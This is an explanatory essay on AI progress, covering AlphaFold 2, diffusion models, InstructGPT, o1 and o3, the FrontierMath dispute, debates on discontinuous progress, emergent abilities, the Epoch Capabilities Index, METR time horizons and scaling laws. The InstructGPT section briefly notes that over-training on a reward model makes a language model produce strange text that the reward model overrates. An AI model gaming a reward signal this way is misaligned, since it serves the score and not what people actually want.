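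CASP, a contest held every two years, measures progress in predicting the shapes of proteins. The organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers. At the 14th contest, in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 got a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on GDT, a measure of how many amino acids are close to their true positions. On the hardest proteins its median was 87, which was 25 points ahead of the next best. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives its typical error in the protein's backbone as 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 ångströms. The runner-up's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

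AlphaFold 2 starts by looking up similar proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, the amino acids there probably touch, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. The program keeps one table of the related sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions. Its network has 48 blocks, each of which uses attention and other operations to update both tables and pass information between them. Some updates work on three positions at a time to keep the distances consistent with a solid object, since A cannot be far from C if both are close to B. The last part of the network places each amino acid in space, and the program then feeds this prediction back in to refine it.

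The known protein shapes were enough to train an accurate network, but DeepMind improved accuracy considerably by adding predicted shapes to the training data. The researchers used a trained network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the most confident predictions, mixed them with the real data and trained a new network from scratch.

The result was so far ahead of the field that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. One of the judges, Andrei Lupas, gave the team a protein whose shape his own laboratory had failed to find in ten years. Using AlphaFold's prediction, his group made sense of its X-ray measurements in half an hour. Both CASP and DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) called the program a solution to the old problem. That description is fair if the problem is to predict a protein's finished shape, since AlphaFold 2 was also accurate on thousands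 of proteins published after its training. The program does not explain how the chain folds into that shape. It also relies heavily on what its designers knew about proteins, and unlike GPT-3 it can do only one task.

### Making pictures by removing noise

AlexNet could name the object in a photograph, but making a convincing new picture was harder. By 2020 the best image generators were generative adversarial networks, pairs of networks in which one makes pictures and the other is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. They could produce sharp images, but they were difficult to train and tended to make only a few kinds of picture.

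Diffusion models replaced them. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had proposed the idea in 2015, borrowing it from the physics of particles that spread through a fluid, and Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel got good pictures from it in 2020. The training program takes a real picture and adds random noise, by the rule

noisy value = √a × original value + √(1 − a) × noise

where a runs from nearly 1 (hardly any noise) to nearly 0 (nothing but noise). Suppose that a dot has a brightness of 0.5, the random noise is −1 and a is 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. The network receives the noisy picture and has to work out what noise went in. If its estimate for this dot is −0.9, the squared error is 0.01, and training corrects the parameters as usual. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture. Turning the rule around gives (−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) ÷ 0.8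 ≈ 0.43, not far from 0.5.

To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes a little and repeats, often hundreds of times. Small steps matter because at first almost any picture could be hidden in the noise, so the network's best estimate of the picture is a blur. As faint shapes emerge, later estimates can build on them and add detail. If the training pictures have captions, the network can also use a description to steer the noise towards, say, a fox in the snow.

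In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI reported that diffusion had overtaken adversarial networks at generating ImageNet pictures. Their model scored 4.59 on a measure of the statistical difference from real photographs, where lower is better, against 6.95 for a leading adversarial network. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which generated pictures from written descriptions, came out in April 2022. That August, Stable Diffusion brought the method to home computers by working on a compressed version of the picture with 48 times fewer numbers. Both systems often got fingers and lettering wrong. Diffusion solved the problem of training because the program adds the noise itself and can always check the network's answer against it.

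### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

GPT-3 was good at continuing text, but people usually wanted it to follow instructions. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, instead of an explanation it might write similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old, because a web page could plausibly continue that way.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a range of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Then the model wrote several answers to each request, and the contractors ranked them. With these rankings the researchers trained a second network, called a reward model, to give an answer a number that reflects how much people would like it. If it gives answer A a 2 and answer B a 1, it is predicting that a person would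 prefer A with a probability of

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(2 − 1)) ≈ 0.73

If the contractor did prefer A, training widens the gap between the numbers. If the contractor preferred B, training narrows or reverses it.

Finally, the language model went through reinforcement learning. It answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model thus supplied the score that conversation had lacked, but this score only estimates what people like. Too much training to raise the score can make a language model produce strange text that the reward model overrates. To prevent this, Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model trained to imitate the contractors.

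The resulting models, called InstructGPT, surprised people who thought mainly about size. Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters chose the tuned one 85% of the time. The tuning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3 originally.

The raters saw requests like those of OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted help with writing and ideas. For such requests, an answer to the question is more useful than even a brilliant continuation of it, so the raters' preference for the small model doesn't mean it was more capable. On several standard tests, the tuning made models slightly worse until the researchers mixed some ordinary next-word prediction back into the training. GPT-3 already had most of the knowledge, and the tuning made it easier to get out.

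OpenAI applied much the same method to conversations, using a newer model, and released the result as ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A million people signed up within five days. The underlying ability had grown over several years, but people outside the field had hardly seen it, so to them machines seemed to have suddenly learned to talk.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The company did not reveal the model's size or how much computing its training took, and described it mainly by its results on exams written for people. GPT-4 scored 163 on the admission test for American law schools, better than about 88% of test-takers, while the previous model, GPT-3.5, beat about 40%. It did less well in mathematics and programming contests. It scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, which is about average, but only 30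 on the AMC 10, which is meant for younger students. In programming contests it ranked in the bottom 5%.

OpenAI also checked how much training on human preferences contributed to GPT-4's exam results. On multiple-choice questions, the model averaged 73.7% before that training and 74.0% after it. This fits the explanation that such training made InstructGPT easier to use but added little to its knowledge.

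The most famous result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at around the 90th percentile, up from around the 10th for GPT-3.5. Eric Martínez disputed the percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024). He argued that it appeared to be based on people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. He estimated that among first-time takers, GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Among those who passed, he put it at about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays.

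Martínez also questioned how the essays had been marked, since the graders had not followed the official procedure. His correction matters more for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers than for measuring progress. GPT-4's 298 was above the pass mark in every state that used the exam, and GPT-3.5's 213 was far below it.

### o1 and reasoning at length

GPT-4 still spent about the same amount of computing on each token, whether the question was easy or hard. A person doing 17 × 24 without paper might think of 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 before answering 408. A language model can do something similar by writing out intermediate steps, because the text it has written becomes input for the next token. In 2022 researchers showed that including examples with worked steps in the prompt made large models much better at word problems, and that even adding a phrase like "Let's think step by step" helped.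 They called the steps a chain of thought.

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason this way. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the training only in outline. Reinforcement learning improved the model's chains of thought, and o1 learned to spot its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first failed. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a test of AI reasoning, says o1 uses chains of thought both in training and when it answers.

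The simplest version of such training uses problems with answers that a computer can check. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and two reach the right answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.2. The two successful attempts are 0.8 above the average and the others are 0.2 below it. The training program makes every token in the successful attempts a little more likely, and every token in the others a little less likely, in proportion to those differences. AlphaGo's policy network had learned from won and lost games in much the same way. Nobody needs to show the model how to check its work, because if checking leads to more right answers, training makes checking more common. It is unknown whether o1 was trained this way, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that one model's accuracy on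 the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

The AIME was also the most striking part of o1's results. It has 15 questions, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is nearly useless. On the 2024 papers, OpenAI found that o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt at each question. GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time, averaged 12% in the announcement's text and 9.3% in its detailed table. On an easier collection of competition problems, scores rose from 60% to 95%. Here are some of the other results from September 2024, all from OpenAI's own tests with one attempt per question:

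| Test | GPT-4o, % | o1, % |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level physics | 59.5 | 92.8 |
| Graduate-level chemistry | 40.2 | 64.7 |
| Graduate-level biology | 61.6 | 69.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.0 | 90.8 |

The gain was more than four times as large in physics as in biology, presumably because physics questions depend more on long calculations and less on knowing facts. Scores on general knowledge had little room left to improve. Human raters comparing answers to open-ended requests strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics and coding, but not for some kinds of writing.

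Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computing power at the time of answering. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's AIME score to 83%, and picking from 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. This gave companies a second way to use computing power, two months before press reports that bigger pre-training runs were bringing smaller gains. But OpenAI plotted computing power on a logarithmic scale, which means that each further improvement took several times as much of it.

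Extra attempts also require a way to judge them. A specially trained version of o1 attempted the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The judging system confirmed which of the thousands of programs worked, and few customers have a system like that.

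### o3 and the FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, on 20 December 2024. The company later said it had used about ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning and still saw clear gains. It claimed that o3 scored 96.7% on the 2024 AIME and set a record on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, but many mathematicians paid more attention to FrontierMath. According to The Decoder, more than 60 leading mathematicians wrote this benchmark's problems to defeat the best AI systems. OpenAI claimed over 25% for o3, while the economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, gives the best earlier score as 2%.

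On the day of the announcement, it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The company also had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many contributing mathematicians had not known this, and that it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score was genuine, but that Epoch had not yet verified it. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but the company had scored its own model and nobody outside could check the result.

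Epoch tested o3 after its public release in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. According to Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched this score, and the company's research chief had said at the time that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every version on sale used less computing than the one it had tested. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes this statement and Epoch's explanation that the two scores might come from different sets of problems, one with 180 and the other with 290.

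The 25% score may therefore have been accurate for a system that nobody could buy. Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that o3 also scored below o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, in Epoch's updated results. But even 10% was about five times the best score before o3, on problems that almost no earlier model could solve.

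## Were these sudden jumps or steady progress?

Even o3's lower FrontierMath score looks like a sudden jump. Whether it was one depends on how fast scores were already rising and how the test turns ability into a score.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, from bridges to explosives, to help judge whether one might happen in AI. For each new record, it measured the size of the discontinuity as the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain, minus the years that had actually passed. It classed discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above that as large. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

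The ImageNet contest began in 2010, when the winner's top-5 error was 28.2%. In 2011 it was 25.8%, an improvement of 2.4 points. AlexNet's error in 2012 was 16.4%, counting only networks trained on the contest's own images. At the earlier rate, that 9.4-point improvement would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

This calculation assumes that the error rate normally falls by the same number of percentage points each year. But cutting it from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The calculation could instead assume that the error rate shrinks by the same proportion each year, or it could use the number of photographs a program labels for each mistake.

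| Measure | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 3 |
| Error compared with the year before | – | × 0.91 | × 0.64 | 4 |
| Photographs per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 6 |

The last column matches AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, which concludes that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years. This is weaker evidence of steady progress than it sounds. On the first measure, even a program that made no mistakes would have been less than ten years ahead of the trend, because 25.8 points is under 11 years of progress at the old rate. Two earlier contests are also too few to show the shape of the trend.

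In later contests, the winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015, a drop of between 29% and 47% each year. AlexNet's 36% cut is typical of that period. 2012 therefore looks like the start of a much faster trend, and anyone who treated AlexNet as a lucky leap would have badly underestimated progress over the next three years. This pattern may be common. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, and in 14 of those such a change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

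### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

AI Impacts has not published a discontinuity figure for Go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play in 2017, which doesn't rule out a sudden jump at the end of that period.

The best record of computer Go's progress comes from public games against people. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts these games on one scale using the handicap, the number of extra stones the weaker side starts with. Go ranks improve from the higher-numbered kyu grades to 1-kyu, then from 1-dan upward, and each grade is worth about one stone. In 1997, the program Handtalk played three strong Taiwanese players, whom the site treats as 6-dan, with an 11-stone handicap. It beat two of them and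 lost to the third, so it was playing at about 6-kyu.

By 2011 a program called Zen had reached 5-dan on a popular Go server, a gain of ten grades in 14 years. The server equates the top professional rank with amateur 9-dan. At the same pace, programs would have gained the remaining four grades by about 2017, a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. This estimate is rough because it relies on two data points from different rating systems. But the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita also extrapolated the trend in 2011 and expected superhuman play in four years, one year too early. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, cites this forecast and adds that progress slowed in the years after it. Someone who extrapolated the trend in early 2015 would therefore have expected AlphaGo's level of play several years later than it came.

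Brundage, writing just before the Lee match, attributes much of AlphaGo's lead to hardware. With one graphics chip and 48 ordinary processors, AlphaGo was only slightly better than the leading programs. With 280 graphics chips and 1,920 processors, its rating rose by more than 800 points. On the rating scale used for Go and chess, a player 800 points ahead should win about 99 games in 100. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. Higher spending therefore explains part of AlphaGo's jump in strength, but the jump still surprised people who had watched only the small projects.

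### Do abilities "emerge" in language models?

Go skill can be measured on a single scale, but a language model has hundreds of skills. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some of these skills appear abruptly. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In one of their examples, only the largest version of GPT-3 could usually add three-digit numbers. They found similar patterns in other companies' models and on dozens of other tasks. If they were right, a company could train a larger model and find that it had a dangerous skill that earlier models had shown no sign of.

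Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. Both rules give full credit for the right answer and none for a near miss.

Such a rule can turn steady improvement into a sudden leap. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, any mistake spoils the answer, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at the next. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve 0.9¹⁰ of the problems, or about 35%. At 99% per step, it will solve about 90%. The effect is even stronger for weaker models:

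| Steps right | Whole problems right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model in the first row gets half the steps right, but it would probably score zero on a test of 100 problems and so appear unable to do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they measured how much of each answer was wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, the sudden rise became gradual. They also used a larger set of problems and found that the small models were occasionally right, which a shorter test had missed. In another experiment, they made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

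Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual improvement, but they doubted that it explained everything, since scores also rose abruptly on some tasks that didn't require a series of steps. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) later gave them some support in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They found that models did no better than chance on certain tasks until their error at predicting text fell below a threshold, even when the scores gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that many reported cases of emergence came from the choice of score, but they never claimed that emergence was impossible.

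The claim that abilities come from nowhere has therefore lost most of its best examples. But usefulness can still jump when the underlying skill improves gradually, because a proof with one wrong step is worth little. Early aviation shows the same effect. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 plane was about as fast as the record-holding ocean liners of 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough to cross an ocean. Speed and range both grew until a plane crossed the Atlantic nonstop in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts counts that flight as a jump equal to 351 years of progress, at the previous rate, in the speed at which a military load could cross the ocean.

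Developers can sometimes forecast a leap by measuring the gradual improvement behind it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. To make such a forecast, a developer has to know in advance which skill matters and have a test on which small models score above zero.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the last steps before AGI

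In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training on human preferences, held a series of written debates about jumps in AI capability. Both thought AI could become extremely powerful, but they disagreed about how much warning the world would get.

Christiano expects that before an AI system does something impressive, another will do it slightly worse. When a skill is valuable, many well-funded groups compete to improve it and use up the easy gains as they find them. Large jumps should therefore happen mainly in areas where few people have been trying, and he thinks computer Go was one. In 2018 he proposed a test based on the world economy. If progress is gradual, world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

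Yudkowsky thinks a small improvement in design can have enormous effects. He compares humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are similar but smaller and who have never built a rocket. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* replies that evolution never selected for rocket-building, so the comparison doesn't show that progress towards a goal tends to jump. Yudkowsky's other main example is AlphaGo. In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argues that AlphaGo added very little to existing technology but still broke the trend in Go. The same wiki page raises the question of whether AlphaGo's strength also jumped inside DeepMind, or whether outsiders saw a jump because they hadn't seen the intermediate versions.

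Christiano would count a four-year doubling of world output as strong confirmation of his view, along with AI that visibly speeds up the economy and research for years before it outclasses people. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if a modest new idea took AI far past the trend while the economy had hardly changed. World output still takes more than 20 years to double, so the economic test is still unresolved.

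The smooth progress so far favours Christiano only slightly, because Yudkowsky's main claim is about the last steps before AGI. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* similarly argues that researchers may smooth a progress curve with many small advances without making a jump just before AGI much less likely. During the debate, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view made few predictions about the years before such a jump.

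They did find one test, whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for giving this the higher probability, but the bet was mostly about how fast AI would improve. A DeepMind system had scored 28 of 42 points the year before, one short of gold, and the 2025 systems scored 35, so a near miss came before the success, as Christiano's view predicts.

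### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To check for smooth progress over several years, researchers need a measure that works for both weak and strong models. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, related by

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.2, a model at 140 should score about 12%, a model at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 about 88%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit the known scores on dozens of benchmarks. Models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models took both tests. Epoch set the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150.

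GPT-4 scored about 126 on this scale in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 three and a half years later. In late 2025 Epoch fitted two straight lines to the best scores over time, and the fit was best when the lines met in April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterwards. This was a change of pace, like the one in image recognition after 2012, and it came five months before o1's release. The exact date is uncertain because progress may have sped up over many months, and the method gives only a single date.

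No release has come close to a ten-year discontinuity on this index. At 15 points a year, a release would have to gain at least 150 points at once, almost four times the gap between GPT-4 and Astra. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold suits technologies such as ships and bridges, but in AI even a two-year jump would be a shock.

The ECI also depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes, most of which have answers a computer can check. A ten-point gain doesn't necessarily represent the same amount of new ability at every level.

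### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and records how often a model succeeds at each one. It then fits a curve that falls from near 100% for short tasks to near 0% for long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In a simplified version,

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

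where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls. With h at 60 minutes and b at 0.9, the model succeeds on 78% of 15-minute tasks and 22% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only about 13 minutes, which is why headlines based on the 50% figure can give an exaggerated idea of what a model does reliably.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By these figures, the horizon doubled about every six months at first, then about every four, and finally every three.

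The last doubling time is the least reliable. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. If METR had 20 eight-hour tasks, with the same b as before, a model that solved 13 would have a horizon of about 16 hours. Solving 15 would raise it to about 27 hours, though luck could easily account for the two extra tasks. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the model is better than its predecessors, but that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

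In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was in this easier range. If Fithian is right, the chart overstates progress before 2025 relative to later progress.

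Witkin's more basic objection, in *Against the METR graph*, is that METR timed too few people, drawn largely from its own circles, and used unrealistic tasks. A computer scores all the tasks, none involves working with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have consequences. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of an employee's work, but weaker reasons to doubt that models have improved, since every model faces the same tasks.

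The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 should make its limit easier to find. But Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates, and an error in the estimated human time would make the horizon wrong too. The update also has more open-ended tasks, including one in which models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### Jumps that a smooth index can hide

An index can rise smoothly even when the skills it measures improve in sudden jumps. If an index averages 40 tests and a model leaps from 5% to 85% on one of them but stays the same on the rest, the index rises by only two points. If the score on a different test jumps that much every month, the index climbs steadily for more than three years. The same can happen with the ECI, although it is more complicated than an average.

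A smooth index can rule out a large jump in most of the tested skills at once, at least among the models it includes, which may not include a company's best. Yudkowsky and Christiano mainly disagreed about whether there would be a jump in the future, which no index can rule out.

An average is also a poor guide to any particular skill. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Someone worried about a specific danger, such as AI that can break into a power company's network without help, needs a test of that skill that gives credit for partial progress. In the ten-step example, the number of completed steps would have risen from five to eight while the share of whole problems solved was still only 11%.

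## How do computing power, data and better methods produce the gains?

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict ordinary text. Its prediction error, a measure that gives partial credit on every word, falls so regularly as models grow that researchers can describe it with a short formula called a scaling law.

### The scaling law

The error for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.11 at a probability of 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. The loss, L, is the average error over a large amount of text.

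At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can be sure how a stranger's sentence will end. A/N^α is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from its limited training text. These two terms together are the reducible error. A, B, α and β are constants chosen to fit the results, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly a larger model or more text reduces the error. The published exponents are 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

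Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with ten times more compute, a developer can increase N and D by any two factors that multiply to ten. Using the published exponents, the best choice is to make the model (N) 2.83 times as large and use 3.53 times as much text (D). Since 2.83^0.34 and 3.53^0.28 are both about 1.42, each term of the reducible error is divided by about 1.42. Ten times more compute therefore removes about 30% of the reducible error.

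| Compute | Reducible error left | Removed by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – |
| 10 | 70% | 30 points |
| 100 | 49% | 21 points |
| 1,000 | 35% | 15 points |
| 10,000 | 24% | 10 points |

Returns diminish at every step. The last increase in the table adds a thousand times as much compute as the first but removes about a third as much error. In the formula, though, more compute always reduces the error a little further.

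That doesn't prove that no wall exists, since the formula only summarises models already trained. It also assumes that developers can keep adding text. If D stops growing, the last term stops shrinking. With the published exponents, that term is about 55% of the reducible error when a developer divides compute well, so even an infinitely large model could remove only the other 45%.

### How the formula has changed

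Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI had reported similar regularities in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, but they recommended using ten times more compute to train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they were, and partly to its much smaller models.

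Many developers had followed the older approach. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters but trained on about 300 billion tokens, no more than the smaller GPT-3. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU and needed less compute to run because it was smaller.

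The advice has held up better than the published numbers. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data for 240 of the models from the colours of a chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the fit worse. The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla. The published formula implied about 70.

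With the corrected exponents, ten times more compute removes 34% of the reducible error instead of 30%. This reduces the compute needed to halve that error from about 90 times the original amount to about 50 times. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. Their results imply a reduction of only 19% for each tenfold increase in compute, so halving the error would take about 1,700 times more compute. It is well established that returns diminish, but how fast they diminish depends on the experiment.

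### From prediction error to useful skill

Chinchilla's error is about 1.94, according to the published formula. Ten times more compute would lower it to about 1.86 and raise the typical probability of the right token from 14.4% to 15.5%. These numbers don't show what the better model can do.

One reason is that the loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for those tokens rises from 10% to 90%. The model now usually gets sums right instead of wrong, but its loss has fallen by only 0.002. Getting better at predicting stock phrases, such as those in cookie notices, might lower the loss more.

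A model can predict text better and still score lower on a test. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026) trained small models using methods published in different years. At their largest scale, the method behind GPT-NeoX predicted unseen text better than the older method behind GPT-2, but it scored lower on a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. They suspect this was due to noise in the benchmark scores.

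Lower error has gone with greater ability across many skills and large differences in compute, so steady gains have needed exponentially growing inputs. If compute grows fourfold a year, as it has for the largest training runs, the published formula implies that about 19% of the remaining reducible error disappears each year. After ten years, compute is about a million times greater and 88% of the reducible error is gone. If a developer instead added its starting amount of compute every year, it would have 11 times as much after ten years and would have removed only 31% of that error. A straight line on a chart of capability can therefore depend on spending that multiplies every year, and the line would flatten if spending rose by only a fixed amount each year.

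### How fast do methods improve?

Better methods let developers get the same result with less compute. If last year's model took 100 units of compute and an equally good one takes 25 this year, methods have improved fourfold. Researchers multiply this gain by the growth in actual compute to get the growth in "effective compute". If developers also use three times as much compute this year, effective compute has grown twelvefold, which means that matching the result with last year's methods would take twelve times as much compute as last year.

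In the best-known estimate, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) put the gain in pre-training at about three times a year from 2012 to 2023, or 22,000 times in total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two later estimates that cover all stages of training. One, from 2025, is 3.5 times a year, and the other, by Ho, is 10 times a year.

Ho explains his higher figure in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, where he gives an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50 times a year. The published estimates for pre-training that he collected run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and most benchmarks saturate before anyone can measure a long trend on them. Some researchers pick a score and track the least compute any model used to reach it each year, but this method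 once gave an estimate of 30,000 times a year, based on only a few models. Others fit a statistical model that assumes all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make Ho's 2024 estimate far too high.

Comparing models directly gives a more believable range. GPT-3 and OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU. From these and similar models, Ho calculates a gain of two to five times a year.

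### Do better methods depend on more compute?

A tenfold gain each year would mean a millionfold improvement in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. But both are transformers, and Ho doubts that the differences in their design could explain an improvement that large.

Gundlach and colleagues have a possible explanation. They trained small transformers with and without the improvements of later years, along with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were common before 2017. Most of the later improvements saved less than half the compute. The switch from LSTMs to transformers mattered much more, and its benefit grew with scale. To reach a fairly high error, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, and to reach a lower one it needed 29 times less. The researchers extended both curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level that the overall trend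 among notable models had reached by 2023, and estimated these gains:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
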